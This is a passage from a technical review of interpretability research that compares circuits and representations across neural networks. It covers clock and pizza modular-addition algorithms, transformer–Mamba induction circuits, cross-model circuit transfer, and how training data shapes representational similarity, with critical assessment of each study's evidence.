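Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that they knew the coset account could not explain, and got results in the same direction, so passing those interventions is only weak evidence for the account. The lack of a guarantee is not strong evidence against an explanation, since the program may make needlessly pessimistic assumptions. But many of the networks without a guarantee did depart from Wu and colleagues' own explanation, even though they had both of the properties that the earlier papers reported.

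### The clock and the pizza

There is a similar dispute about modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that networks with the same circular features can add them in different ways. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. In a standard transformer, attention weights depend on the input, so attention can multiply the cosines and sines as the angle-addition identities require. They called this the clock algorithm. They also trained a version with fixed attention weights, where attention can only add the two embeddings, and found that it used a different method, the pizza algorithm.

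The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two numbers' positions on the circle:

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The midpoint lies in the direction of half the sum's angle, or in the opposite direction if the factor in front is negative. Doubling the angle gives the right answer in both cases, because the extra half turn becomes a full turn. ReLU units can double the angle approximately, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value. For 10 + 5 modulo 12, the midpoint is (−0.18, −0.18), at 225 degrees. Doubling gives 450 degrees, equivalent to 90, so the answer is again 3.

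The pizza method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. In arithmetic modulo 12, the midpoints for 10 + 4 and 7 + 1 are both at the centre, but the answers are 2 and 8. The pizza method's scores are the clock method's scores multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is only 0.26 for 10 + 5. Using several circles helps because a pair with low scores on one can have higher scores on another. The fixed-attention network's accuracy was 32.8 percent with one circle and 91.4 percent with three, while the standard network reached 100 percent with three.

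Zhong and colleagues used this extra factor to tell the algorithms apart. When they isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in its scores, compared with about 75 percent for the clock formula. They also compared how small changes to each of the two input embeddings affect a score. These effects should be identical under the pizza algorithm but generally not under the clock algorithm. Their average similarity was 99 percent for the fixed-attention network and 33 percent for the standard one.

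To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, they trained networks with attention ranging from fixed to standard. Networks learned the clock when attention was strong and the pizza when it was weak, and wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the clock. They suggest this is because widening a network increases the capacity of its linear layers more than that of its attention, whose weights remain single numbers. Some networks may use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others.

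Many networks fit neither description. Only 34 percent of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and the share was between 6 and 12 percent for those with two to four layers. The others arranged numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left mostly unexplained. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls the circular arrangement a robust regularity and cites seven studies that report it.

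### Whether the two algorithms are one

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks, pizzas and ordinary MLPs all use the same algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For instance, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In a network, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of numbers with similar angles, and the correct answer is the number that is in all the sets. Because the sets are approximate, this also works when p is a prime such as 59, where the exact theorem can't split the problem into smaller ones.

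They trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. In every architecture, a typical first-layer unit's weighted sum was close to a cosine of a plus a cosine of b. Replacing units with fitted formulas preserved accuracy across a wide range of training settings. They also proved that a number of frequencies proportional to log p is enough to give the correct answer a clear lead over wrong ones, and the number that networks learned grew at about this rate.

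McCracken and colleagues accept that clock and pizza circuits may compute these features in very different ways. Their algorithm is a template that different circuits can implement. It rules out some alternatives, such as memorising every sum, but almost any network that adds up a few waves that all peak at the right answer would fit it. Two networks can therefore match at this level more easily than at the level of circuits.

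In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), who include some of the same researchers, made the stronger claim that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. They grouped first-layer units by frequency and examined the shape that their weighted sums trace out over all pairs of inputs. In a clock, these sums should depend only on a + b and so form a circle, while in a pizza they should form a filled disc of midpoints. The researchers found the same disc in one of Zhong and colleagues' clock networks and one of their pizza networks. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the patterns of which inputs most activated each unit were also very similar under standard and fixed attention, although the small difference was statistically significant.

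This contradicts the clock account of the first layer, but it doesn't make the two kinds of network identical, because the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured in scores and gradients remain. Whether the networks have "the same circuit" depends on the level of description:

| What one compares | Same with standard and fixed attention? |
|---|---|
| Answers to every sum | Yes, once both are fully accurate |
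| General method | Yes, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| Shape of first-layer activations at one frequency | Very nearly, according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
| How scores depend on a − b | No, according to Zhong and colleagues |
| Frequencies used | Not necessarily, even between seeds of one design |

Units with different frequencies can sometimes be matched. McCracken and colleagues could make such units look alike by renumbering the inputs, which amounts to giving one network d·a whenever the other gets a. The usual matching methods would miss this correspondence because they give both networks the same inputs.

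In a fourth design in Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' study, how well a linear map matches two networks depends on the direction of comparison. When an MLP receives the two embeddings side by side instead of added together, its activations form a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface, in four dimensions. These activations keep the cosines and sines of a and b separate. A linear map can add them to produce the disc exactly, but the best linear map from the disc to the torus recovers only half of the variance. The researchers count this as universality because the disc is a projection of the torus, though the two would count as different under a stricter definition.

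### Several circuits in one network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that both of the main strategies for explaining a network gave more than one explanation, whereas the comparison so far has assumed that each network has one correct explanation. One strategy is to find a part of the network that reproduces its behaviour and then interpret that part. This produced multiple circuits for the same behaviour and multiple interpretations of a single circuit. The other strategy is to start with a candidate algorithm and search the network's activations for a place that behaves like it under intervention. Several algorithms passed this test, and a single algorithm could match different parts of the same network.

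A small constructed example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network must output 1 when exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1, and 0 otherwise. It has four units:

u₁ = ReLU(a − b),  u₂ = ReLU(b − a),  u₃ = ReLU(a + b),  u₄ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

The network computes ½(u₁ + u₂) + ½(u₃ − 2u₄) and counts anything above 0.25 as a 1. The first two units check whether the inputs differ. The last two count the inputs that are 1 and cancel the count when both are 1. If a researcher deletes either pair, the total falls from 1 to 0.5 when exactly one input is 1 and stays at 0 otherwise, so every answer is still correct. Each pair is therefore a circuit that reproduces the behaviour by itself. Even a single unit can be interpreted in more than one way. One could describe u₁ as detecting "a and not b" or "a is greater than b", and only inputs other than 0 and 1 could distinguish the two.

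Now suppose a second network has only the first pair and a third has only the last pair. The original network shares a working circuit with each of them, but they share none with each other. Finding matching circuits in two networks therefore shows that they have an explanation in common, but doesn't rule out that either has others. Finding different circuits doesn't show that the networks differ, because the search may have picked out different parts of the same mixture. Any formal test of whether two models share an interpretation has to allow for this. A sensible baseline would be to run the search several times on one network and measure how often the results differ, just as comparisons of SAEs need a baseline from two dictionaries trained on the same model.

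*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* suggests that researchers could stop requiring explanations to be unique and ask only that they predict a network's behaviour or help people control it. On that view, a correspondence between two networks is useful if an intervention that works in one also works in the other, whether or not it reflects the only circuit there. The paper also mentions a stricter approach, in which each explanation is checked against several complementary criteria.

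### Number representations in language models

Language models also learn periodic features of numbers, without being trained specifically on modular addition. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a Fourier transform to measure how strongly the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 vary at each period. They found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including transformers, recurrent networks and older word embeddings. Even a count of how often each number occurs in the training text had the same peaks.

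But a peak doesn't mean that one can read off a number's last digit. Suppose a model represented each number below 100 by the sum of its digits. The average sum would be higher for numbers ending in 7 than for those ending in 2, which would produce a peak at period 10. Yet a digit sum of 9 could come from any of ten numbers, such as 9, 18 or 27, all with different last digits. Fu and colleagues prove more generally that a peak is necessary for a linear classifier to recover the remainder, but that a peak of any size can coexist with accuracy barely above chance.

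They then trained models of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of text and tested how well a linear classifier could recover each number's remainder from its embedding. A score of 0 meant chance and 100 meant perfect accuracy. For the last digit, the classifier scored 85 on a transformer's embeddings and 78 on those of Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent design. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, had a larger peak at period 10 than the transformer, but the classifier did no better than chance on its embeddings. Adding residual connections to the LSTM let it learn remainders that the classifier could recover.

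When the researchers replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random according to overall frequency, the peaks remained but the transformer's score fell to chance. Moving numbers into unrelated texts while keeping their sequences intact reduced the score for the last digit from 85 to 29. The peaks therefore depend only on how often each number occurs, while readable remainders depend on how numbers occur with words and with one another.

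Models trained from scratch on addition learned different representations of numbers depending on how the numbers were split into tokens. In one setup, numbers had up to nine digits and each token held three, so the model had to add modulo 1,000 at every position. Remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 could be read almost perfectly from these models, whichever of two algorithms was used to train them. In the other setup, each number and each sum fitted into one token, so the task had no modular steps. The periods these models learned varied with the training algorithm and the seed, and the remainders could not be read from them.

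Fu and colleagues' results are evidence of shared features in only some of these systems. The peaks alone show only that the embeddings reflect the same statistics of the text. Readable remainders are stronger evidence because they show that transformers and some recurrent networks represent the same property in a linearly accessible form, although the researchers did not match the directions across models. The study does not show shared circuits, because it does not trace how later layers use the embeddings. A transformer trained on the original text learned addition faster than one trained on text with randomly replaced numbers, which suggests that the features are useful, but models could still use them in as many ways as the small networks do.

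## Matching circuits across large language and vision models

Researchers can't yet explain large language and vision models as fully as the small arithmetic networks. When they claim that two large models share a circuit, they therefore have only partial evidence, such as where the circuit is, when it appears in training and what happens when they remove it.

### Five kinds of correspondence

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), Sean Trott considers what it means for two language models to have the same circuit. A summary, *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, gives the example of an imaginary paper that finds two attention heads in layer 4 of Pythia-14M that link adjectives to their nouns. Heads, like units, have no fixed order within a layer, so a copy trained from another seed need not use the same two. Trott proposes five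 kinds of correspondence that could carry over:

| Correspondence | What two matching circuits have in common |
|---|---|
| Functional | Removing either one changes its model's behaviour in the same way |
| Developmental | They appear at similar points in training |
| Positional | They are in similar layers, counted from the input or as a share of total depth |
| Relational | They have similar internal structure and similar links to other components |
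| Configurational | They have similar positions in the space of possible weights |

Trott considers function the most important criterion for matching circuits. Induction circuits, which continue a repeated sequence, have the same function and a similar internal structure in many models. They appear at similar depths in the network and at similar times in training. Trott knows of no study that has compared their positions in weight space.

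To test the scheme, Trott looked for previous-token heads, which attend from each token to the one before it, in four sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds of each. At several points in training, Trott ran English sentences through every model and measured how much attention each head gave to the preceding token. The heads appeared at very similar times in different seeds of the same size, and at fairly similar times across sizes. In larger models they appeared earlier and developed faster, and the strongest heads gave more attention to the preceding token.

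The higher scores may partly reflect the number of heads. Pythia-14M has 24 and Pythia-410M has 384, and the highest score among 384 heads will tend to exceed the highest among 24 even if heads in both models develop alike. Trott also points out that the test measured only attention. It did not intervene on the heads, so it does not establish that they have the same function.

### A transformer and a Mamba model

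Wang and colleagues tested whether language models with different architectures learn similar features and circuits. They compared Pythia-160M, a 12-layer transformer, with a 24-layer Mamba model of 130 million parameters. Each Mamba layer uses a short convolution to mix each token with the three before it, then updates a state that it carries forward through the text. Mamba has no attention heads. Both models were trained on the Pile with the same tokenizer, so they differ mainly in architecture.

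The researchers trained an SAE on the residual stream after every layer of both models. Using a million tokens of text, they then found the Mamba feature that correlated best with each Pythia feature, whatever its layer. They made the same comparison with a second set of SAEs for the same Pythia model, and with SAEs for a Pythia model trained from another seed:

| Pythia-160M's features compared with | Average best correlation |
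|---|---|
| A second set of SAEs for the same model | 0.81 |
| SAEs for a Pythia model from another seed | 0.76 |
| SAEs for Mamba | 0.74 |

Most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation therefore appears even when both sets of SAEs are trained on the same model. Changing the architecture lowers the average correlation by only 0.02 more than changing the seed does. But the real effect of architecture could be larger, because Mamba has twice as many layers and so twice as many candidate features, which makes a high best correlation easier to find.

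Matching features tended to be at the same relative depth. A feature in layer 4 of Pythia usually had its best match around layer 8 of Mamba. But individual neurons showed almost no similarity between the two models.

More than 30 percent of Pythia's features had a match with a correlation above 0.95. These mostly respond to one token, such as a punctuation mark or a prefix. Features with a broader meaning usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, because two features can respond to the same theme but differ in strength on particular examples. Most features with correlations below about 0.2 had no clear meaning. Two models with the same tokenizer can easily share single-token features, so the average of 0.74 is weaker evidence that they share abstract ones. The researchers got similar but slightly lower results with RWKV, another architecture.

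They also compared induction circuits. When a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again later, many language models predict B. Transformers do this mainly with two attention heads. A previous-token head copies information about A to the position of B. When A recurs, an induction head attends to the position after an earlier A and copies the token at that position.

Wang and colleagues traced Mamba's version with path patching. They ran the model on a repeated sequence and on an altered one in which another token replaced the first A or B. They then moved activations from the altered run into the normal run along a single route, and measured the change in the score for B:

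1. Replacing the state of layer 17 just before the second A lowered the score by 8 to 10 points. Layer 20 had a weaker effect and most other layers had almost none.
2. Within layer 17, only the input to the state at the token after B mattered. Replacing it lowered the score by 9 to 17 points, while replacing the input at A or B had no effect.
3. That input combines information from both tokens. Replacing what the convolution received from either A or B lowered the score by at least 8 points.

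Both models therefore store B together with the token before it, A, and retrieve B when A recurs. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two models implement the same algorithm, but Mamba combines A and B one token later than a transformer does, which they call the "off-by-one" motif. Mamba's design does not require the delay. They found it again in early tests on a second task but could not explain it.

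The circuits match at the level of the algorithm, and interventions provide good support for this match. They can't be matched part by part, because a convolution and a state perform the functions of two attention heads. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they compared the circuits by inspection, without a numerical measure of similarity.

### The same task with different heads

Circuits match less consistently across models on other tasks. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* examines how models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters compare two numbers. Qwen models of different sizes share a circuit in which a few attention heads write the relevant signal. In models from other families, the information appears much earlier and is spread over many components. As with linear maps between families, this comparison does not separate the effects of training data, architecture and tokenizer.

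*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compares three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are dense models trained on different data, while OLMoE is a mixture of experts. One of the four tasks was indirect-object identification, in which a model must complete a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to" with "Anna".

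An earlier analysis of GPT-2 small had found several kinds of head that contribute to this task. Name movers attend to the name that should come next, and S-inhibition heads attend to the repeated name and suppress it. Xu identified heads in each model by their attention patterns, then replaced the output of each group with its average over all the prompts. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points:

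| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| *Accuracy before removal* | *90.4%* | *87.8%* | *58.6%* |

A different group of heads matters most in each model. Removing random heads from the same layers usually did much less damage than removing a group, although for OLMo's name movers the difference was small compared with the variation between random sets.

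The models still have more in common than the largest effects suggest. Removing S-inhibition heads lowers accuracy by almost the same amount in Pythia and OLMo. In OLMoE it leaves accuracy unchanged but reduces the gap between the two names' scores from 3.95 to 0.95. These heads therefore contribute in all three models, but the models differ in what else they depend on.

Xu's central claim, that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model have the same main group of heads with a similar effect, is too strong. In the task where the model reads where two people live and has to recall one person's city, removing previous-token heads lowers OLMo's score by 32 points and OLMoE's by 38. The groups also differ in size, because Xu took the top five heads for the task-specific patterns but every previous-token head above a threshold. With only one copy of each model, we can't tell how much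 of the variation comes from the model family and how much would also appear between two seeds.

The city task also shows that an attention pattern is not enough to establish a head's function. Xu selected the five heads in Pythia that attended most to the correct city at the end of the prompt. Removing them raised accuracy from 49 to 86 percent. Four of the five mainly attend to the first token of the text, and Xu suggests that what they write there interferes with the task. Heads with the expected pattern could therefore help one model and hinder another.

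### Learning the correspondence between components

Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, trained a map between the circuits of a small and a larger model instead of looking for known types of head. They first scored every attention head and MLP block in the small model for its importance to a task. A matrix W then converts this list of scores, s, into scores for the larger model's components:

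ŝ = sW,  m = σ(ŝ)

The function σ squeezes each score into a number between 0 and 1. The researchers ran the larger model on an altered prompt that removed the information needed for the task. They then set each component j to

mⱼ × (its normal activation) + (1 − mⱼ) × (its activation on the altered prompt)

Training adjusted W so that the model's output returned to normal while the sum of the mⱼ stayed small. W can spread one component's importance over many others, so the correspondence is linear rather than one-to-one.

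Mapping Llama-3 1B to 3B, with six tasks, gave the best results. The researchers ranked the 3B model's components by their predicted importance and measured how much of the model's performance returned as they kept more of those components. On tasks left out of training, the map scored 0.44 on average, compared with 0.25 for an untrained matrix and 0.38 for importance measured directly in the 3B model. Shuffling the 1B model's importance scores removed much of the advantage, so the map does use information about which of the 1B model's components matter.

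However, some of the left-out tasks were similar to tasks used in training. When the researchers left out addition, they still trained on subtraction, and when they left out one of the two science-question tasks, they still trained on the other. The match with direct measurement also depends on direct measurement doing badly in the 3B model. On a multiple-choice task in Llama-3 8B, direct measurement scored 1.02, while a map from the 1B model scored at most 0.51.

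For Qwen-2.5, a map from the 0.5B to the 1.5B model scored 0.30 on the same task, against 1.07 for direct measurement. Shao and colleagues report this as a recovery of 27.8 percent, but an untrained matrix scores 0.25, so training closes only about 6 percent of the gap between that score and direct measurement. The experiment is good evidence that circuit information can transfer between two particular Llama models, but much weaker evidence that it transfers in general.

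### Universal Circuits in vision models

Attention heads and MLP blocks are coarse units, since each can handle many features. Researchers can trace finer circuits with transcoders, which are sparse replacements for MLP layers. A transcoder takes a layer's input and predicts the layer's output as a sum of a few feature directions. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that takes its input from one layer can also contribute to the MLP outputs of later layers, so researchers can follow a chain of features through the whole network.

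In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues extended this method across two models as well as across layers, much as a crosscoder extends an SAE, and called the result Universal Circuits. For pairs of large vision models, they pruned the features down to the circuit each model uses for a class, such as "rabbit", and looked for features that remained in both circuits. A few hundred of these shared features per pair recovered 89 to 98 percent of the full circuits' classification accuracy in both models.

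The models shared hundreds of other features that were kept in only one model's circuit. For example, both models might represent grass, but only one might use it as evidence of a rabbit. Comparing feature dictionaries alone could not detect this difference in how the models use a shared feature.

Thasarathan and colleagues also used the shared features to transfer the ability to recognise a class from one model to another without training the receiving model's weights, though they had already trained the shared transcoder on both models. This transfer is stronger evidence than overlap because features taken from one model's circuit had to work in the other.

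The accuracy figures are measured against the full circuits built from the transcoder's features, not against the original networks, so they depend on how faithfully the transcoder describes the two models. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful...* argues that the sparsity penalty tends to make these transcoders miss features in middle layers. This would be a particular problem when comparing models. If two networks reached the same result through different intermediate steps and the transcoder skipped those steps in both, the networks would look more alike than they are.

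### How much circuits vary within one model

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the circuits found within a single model vary, for each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each model had to copy a word that had followed the same five words earlier in the prompt. An algorithm found each circuit by removing connections between components one at a time, as long as the model's output barely changed. The researchers repeated the search with fresh samples of words from the same frequency range.

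They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of connections that two circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them. When they repeated the search within the same model, the index was 0.79 for Pythia-70M but only 0.39 for Pythia-1.4B. At 0.39, two circuits of equal size share about 56 percent of their connections.

Yet the circuits worked almost interchangeably. In the four larger models, the connections shared across most word frequencies recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. When the researchers trained small transformers to use different components for two different rules, the same methods correctly found circuits that differed in both structure and function. Low overlap between two models is therefore weak evidence that they compute differently, unless it is clearly lower than the overlap between repeated searches within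 each model.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found that a circuit's accuracy could appear up to 85 percentage points higher when they kept every outgoing connection of a selected component instead of only the selected connections. Researchers who compare whole heads may therefore credit a circuit with performance that depends on connections outside it.

High overlap can be just as misleading. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, indirect-object identification and science questions, from five language models. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples of a task, then defined the task's circuit as the parts that appeared in at least half of them. Their main method gave these results:

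| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Typical share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 89% | 4% |
| Extra accuracy lost when removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of whole components are consistent from one example to the next but hardly specific to a task. On average, the circuits for two different tasks had a Jaccard index of 0.56. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Circuits made of neurons are far more specific to a task, but most of their neurons change from one example to the next. SAE features in Gemma-2-2B showed a similar pattern to neurons.

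The choice of search method also has a large effect on which circuit is found. Two methods applied to the same task and model found component circuits with an overlap of only 0.23. The circuits that one of these methods found for different tasks overlapped more than twice as much. A comparison between models should therefore use the same method for both.

It should also include mismatched tasks. If model A's circuit for one task resembles model B's circuit for an unrelated task as closely as it resembles B's circuit for the same task, the overlap reflects general-purpose components. For Universal Circuits, one could compare the first model's rabbit circuit with the second model's truck circuit. Shao and colleagues could apply their map to the small model's scores for the wrong task. Shuffling the scores doesn't rule out general-purpose components as the explanation, because it also removes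 whatever is common to all tasks.

### Comparing algorithms without writing them down

One model can yield many circuits and, as in the small constructed network, more than one explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) therefore compares whole sets of networks instead of single circuits. It defines an interpretation as a high-level description of the steps a model takes, such as "sort the list, then check whether it runs from 1 to 10", and an implementation as any network that the description fits. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

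This definition extends to approximate matches. Let I₁ and I₂ be the implementations of two interpretations on the same architecture, and let d be a distance between networks. For each network in one set, find the closest network in the other set. The distance between the interpretations, d_interp, is the largest of these gaps in either direction:

d_interp = max( max over F in I₁ of d(F, I₂),  max over G in I₂ of d(G, I₁) )

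where d(F, I₂) is the distance from F to the closest member of I₂. (For infinite sets, the exact definition uses limits instead of maxima and minima.) The interpretations are ε-equivalent if this distance is below ε.

As with modular addition, whether circuits match across networks depends on the level of description. Every network that solves a task can be described as turning each input into the correct output, so at that level they all match.

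No one can list all the implementations, so Sun and Toneva sample them. Their algorithm, Congruity, works as follows:

1. Make two variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit for the task. If the circuit is right, the variants have the same interpretation as the original.
2. Measure how far apart two networks are by how badly linear maps predict each one's activations from the other's.
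3. Check whether a variant of the first model is at least as close to the other variant of the same model as it is to a variant of the second. Record 1 if it is and 0 if not. Then do the same starting from the second model.
4. Repeat this n times and add up the results to get s. The score is 1 − |s/n − 1|.

Ten repetitions give 20 comparisons. If variants of the same model are closer in all 20, s/n is 2 and the score is 0, so the models are easy to tell apart. If this happens in only 11, s/n is 1.1 and the score is 0.9, as expected when the two models' variants are thoroughly mixed.

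The score can also be high for models that are easy to tell apart. Suppose the first model's variants are all close to one point, and the second model's are spread over a high-dimensional sphere around it. Each variant of the first model is closer to the first model's other variants than to the second model's. But two random points on such a sphere are usually about 1.4 times as far from each other as from the centre, so each variant of the second model is also closer to the first model's variants than to the others of its own model. The results are then all 1 in one direction and all 0 in the other, and the score is a perfect 1. Reporting the two directions separately would reveal this.

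### How well Congruity works

Sun and Toneva first tested Congruity on a task with known answers: deciding whether ten numbers are a reordering of 1 to 10. They wrote six programs for it, four based on sorting and two on counting, converted them into transformers, and generated 100 variants of each with different weights and architectures. Scores were high between variants of the same program, averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the score also reflects broad similarities between algorithms.

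The next test used indirect-object identification in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Earlier studies had found that two sizes of GPT-2 share a circuit for this task and that Pythia models share a different one. Congruity scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. However, Pythia-160M scored higher than expected with GPT2-medium, as did Pythia-410M with GPT2-small, and Sun and Toneva offer only a tentative explanation.

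The two families also differ in their training data and tokenizers, either of which could make their activations less alike. Separating these causes would require models from different families that use the same algorithm, or models from one family that use different algorithms. The test with known programs comes closer to this, but all its variants of a program came from one original, so it doesn't show that Congruity would detect the same algorithm in two networks that learned it independently. In Chughtai and colleagues' account of group operations, two networks can follow the same three steps with representations that no linear map can match. Congruity could easily classify such networks as different.

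Making the variants for congruity also requires a circuit for each model. Researchers don't have to explain what the circuit does, but they still have to find it, and the search may give a different circuit for each sample of inputs.

### What the guarantees require

Sun and Toneva prove two bounds that connect similar activations to equivalent interpretations. Let D be the error of the linear maps between the two models' activations. The first bound limits how different the interpretations can be:

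d_interp ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + D + 2ω + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ

Here κ₁ and κ₂ are the largest distances between any two implementations of each interpretation. Δ is an upper bound on the difference between the models' outputs, and ω is the error from using activations in place of the circuits. δ₁ and δ₂ are the errors of the linear maps that convert each layer's activations into the model's output and back.

The second bound works in the other direction. If the interpretations are ε-equivalent, then

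ε ≥ (D − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (L + 1)

where L limits how much a small change in the first model's circuit can alter its activations. Suppose D is 0.5, δ₁ and δ₂ are 0.05 each, Δ is 0.1 and L is 1. Then ε is at least 0.15, so the interpretations can't be exactly equivalent.

Sun and Toneva describe similar activations as necessary and sufficient for equivalence, but the first bound supports sufficiency only when κ₁ and κ₂ are small. Even if the activations match perfectly and every error is zero, the bound is still κ₁ + κ₂. If implementations of each interpretation can be up to 1 apart, the bound allows the two interpretations to be up to 2 apart. Implementations of an abstract description such as "store the pair and retrieve it later" can differ greatly, so the bound is least informative for the kind of match that Wang and colleagues found between Pythia and Mamba.

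Requiring a small δ is also demanding, because the activations of every compared layer must be linearly recoverable from the model's final output. Early layers of a language model probably contain many details of the text that barely affect the next token. If so, δ would be large, and the second bound could fall below zero, where it rules out nothing.

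## How training data changes what two networks share

To isolate the effect of training data, researchers have to train the networks themselves and vary the data, because comparisons between model families don't isolate it.

### Shared images, shared classes and shared labels

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) ran a direct experiment of this kind in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*. They trained pairs of networks with the same architecture and measured each pair's similarity with CKA. The pairs included ResNet-18 image classifiers, variational autoencoders (networks that compress an image and rebuild it) and small GPT-style language models. They repeated each image experiment with ten random seeds and each text experiment with six.

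In one design, both networks learned the same classes from equally large training sets that shared a fraction α of the images in each class. The researchers raised α from 0 (no shared images) to 1 (identical sets). For language models, they divided a text into blocks and shared some of the blocks. CKA rose steadily with α in nearly every case, both on new images from the same collection and on unfamiliar ones, such as photographs of house numbers. The exceptions were among the autoencoders, which the researchers suspect were too small to learn rich representations.

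Li, Vu and colleagues set the overlap themselves, so they can conclude that it caused the rise in similarity. But even at α = 0, both training sets come from the same collection and cover the same classes. The experiment therefore measures how much similarity comes from sharing particular examples, beyond any that comes from training on the same kinds of data.

They also varied how many classes the two networks had in common. This changes the data as well as the task, because networks that share a class also share its images. For language models, they varied how many collections of text the two models shared. CKA again rose with overlap, except in classifiers trained on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which have 100 and 200 classes. On new images from the training distribution, these classifiers were more similar when they shared fewer classes.

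Li, Vu and colleagues attribute this to a wider spread of activations at high overlap. They plotted CIFAR-100 activations with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. The points ranged from −95 to 95 at an overlap of 0.8, but only from −50 to 50 at 0.2. This explanation is unconvincing, because t-SNE does not preserve distances and CKA ignores overall scale.

The choice of test images may matter more. In these plots, the test images came only from classes that both networks had learned. If each network learned 50 classes, the images would cover 10 classes at an overlap of 0.2 and 40 at 0.8. If the CKA scores used the same images, higher overlap also meant testing on more classes, with more relationships between them on which the two networks could disagree. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, which leaves less room for this effect.

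To vary the task while holding the images fixed, the researchers built a collection called ColorShapeDigit800K. Every image combines a shape, a digit and a colour, and only the labels change:

| Labels for the two networks | Attributes in common | Number of classes |
|---|---|---|
| Shape; digit | None | 8 and 10 |
| Two attributes each, such as shape and digit; shape and colour | One | 80 to 100 each |
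| Shape, digit and colour; the same | All three | 800 each |

CKA rose with the number of attributes the labels had in common, as expected from the earlier example of network D, since a classifier that only has to name shapes need not represent digits. However, labels with more attributes in common were also more detailed. Detailed labels could make networks more similar by forcing each one to represent everything in the image, whether or not the other has the same task. Training two networks from different seeds to name only shapes would help to separate these explanations, because their tasks would be identical but have few classes.

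To compare the designs, Li, Vu and colleagues calculated the mutual information between the amount of overlap and the CKA score. It was 0.360 for shared images, 0.566 for shared labels on fixed images, and 0.747 for shared classes, where task and data overlap rise together. They conclude that combining task and data overlap has the strongest effect.

Mutual information measures how well the overlap level predicts the score, not how far the score rises. A rise from 0.50 to 0.52 that hardly varied between seeds could have higher mutual information than a rise from 0.3 to 0.9 that varied a lot. Mutual information also ignores direction, so if any scores from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet fell as overlap increased, they would raise the figure for shared classes just as rising scores would. Its maximum also depends on the number of overlap levels, and the fixed-image design had only three. The figures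 therefore don't establish that sharing a task matters more than sharing data.

CKA doesn't provide a map between networks, so the rise in CKA doesn't show which features or units they have come to share. The rise could come entirely from the few directions along which activations vary most. The researchers also acknowledge that there is no agreed threshold for strong alignment, and that they tested only pairs of small networks with the same architecture.

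### A planted cue and the path between two networks

In an earlier experiment, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) tested what each network relies on. For *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, they trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 images with a small added box whose position depended on the class, so a network could get the right answer from the box alone. They trained other networks on the same images without boxes.

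They call two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input, such as moving the box or replacing the object, leave both unaffected. Moving the box greatly reduced the accuracy of networks trained with it but made no difference to the others. Changing the training data had therefore changed what the networks relied on, although the architecture and the classes were the same. But the definition concerns only behaviour, so two networks could rely on the same parts of the input and still process them with different circuits, as the clock and pizza accounts of modular addition illustrate.

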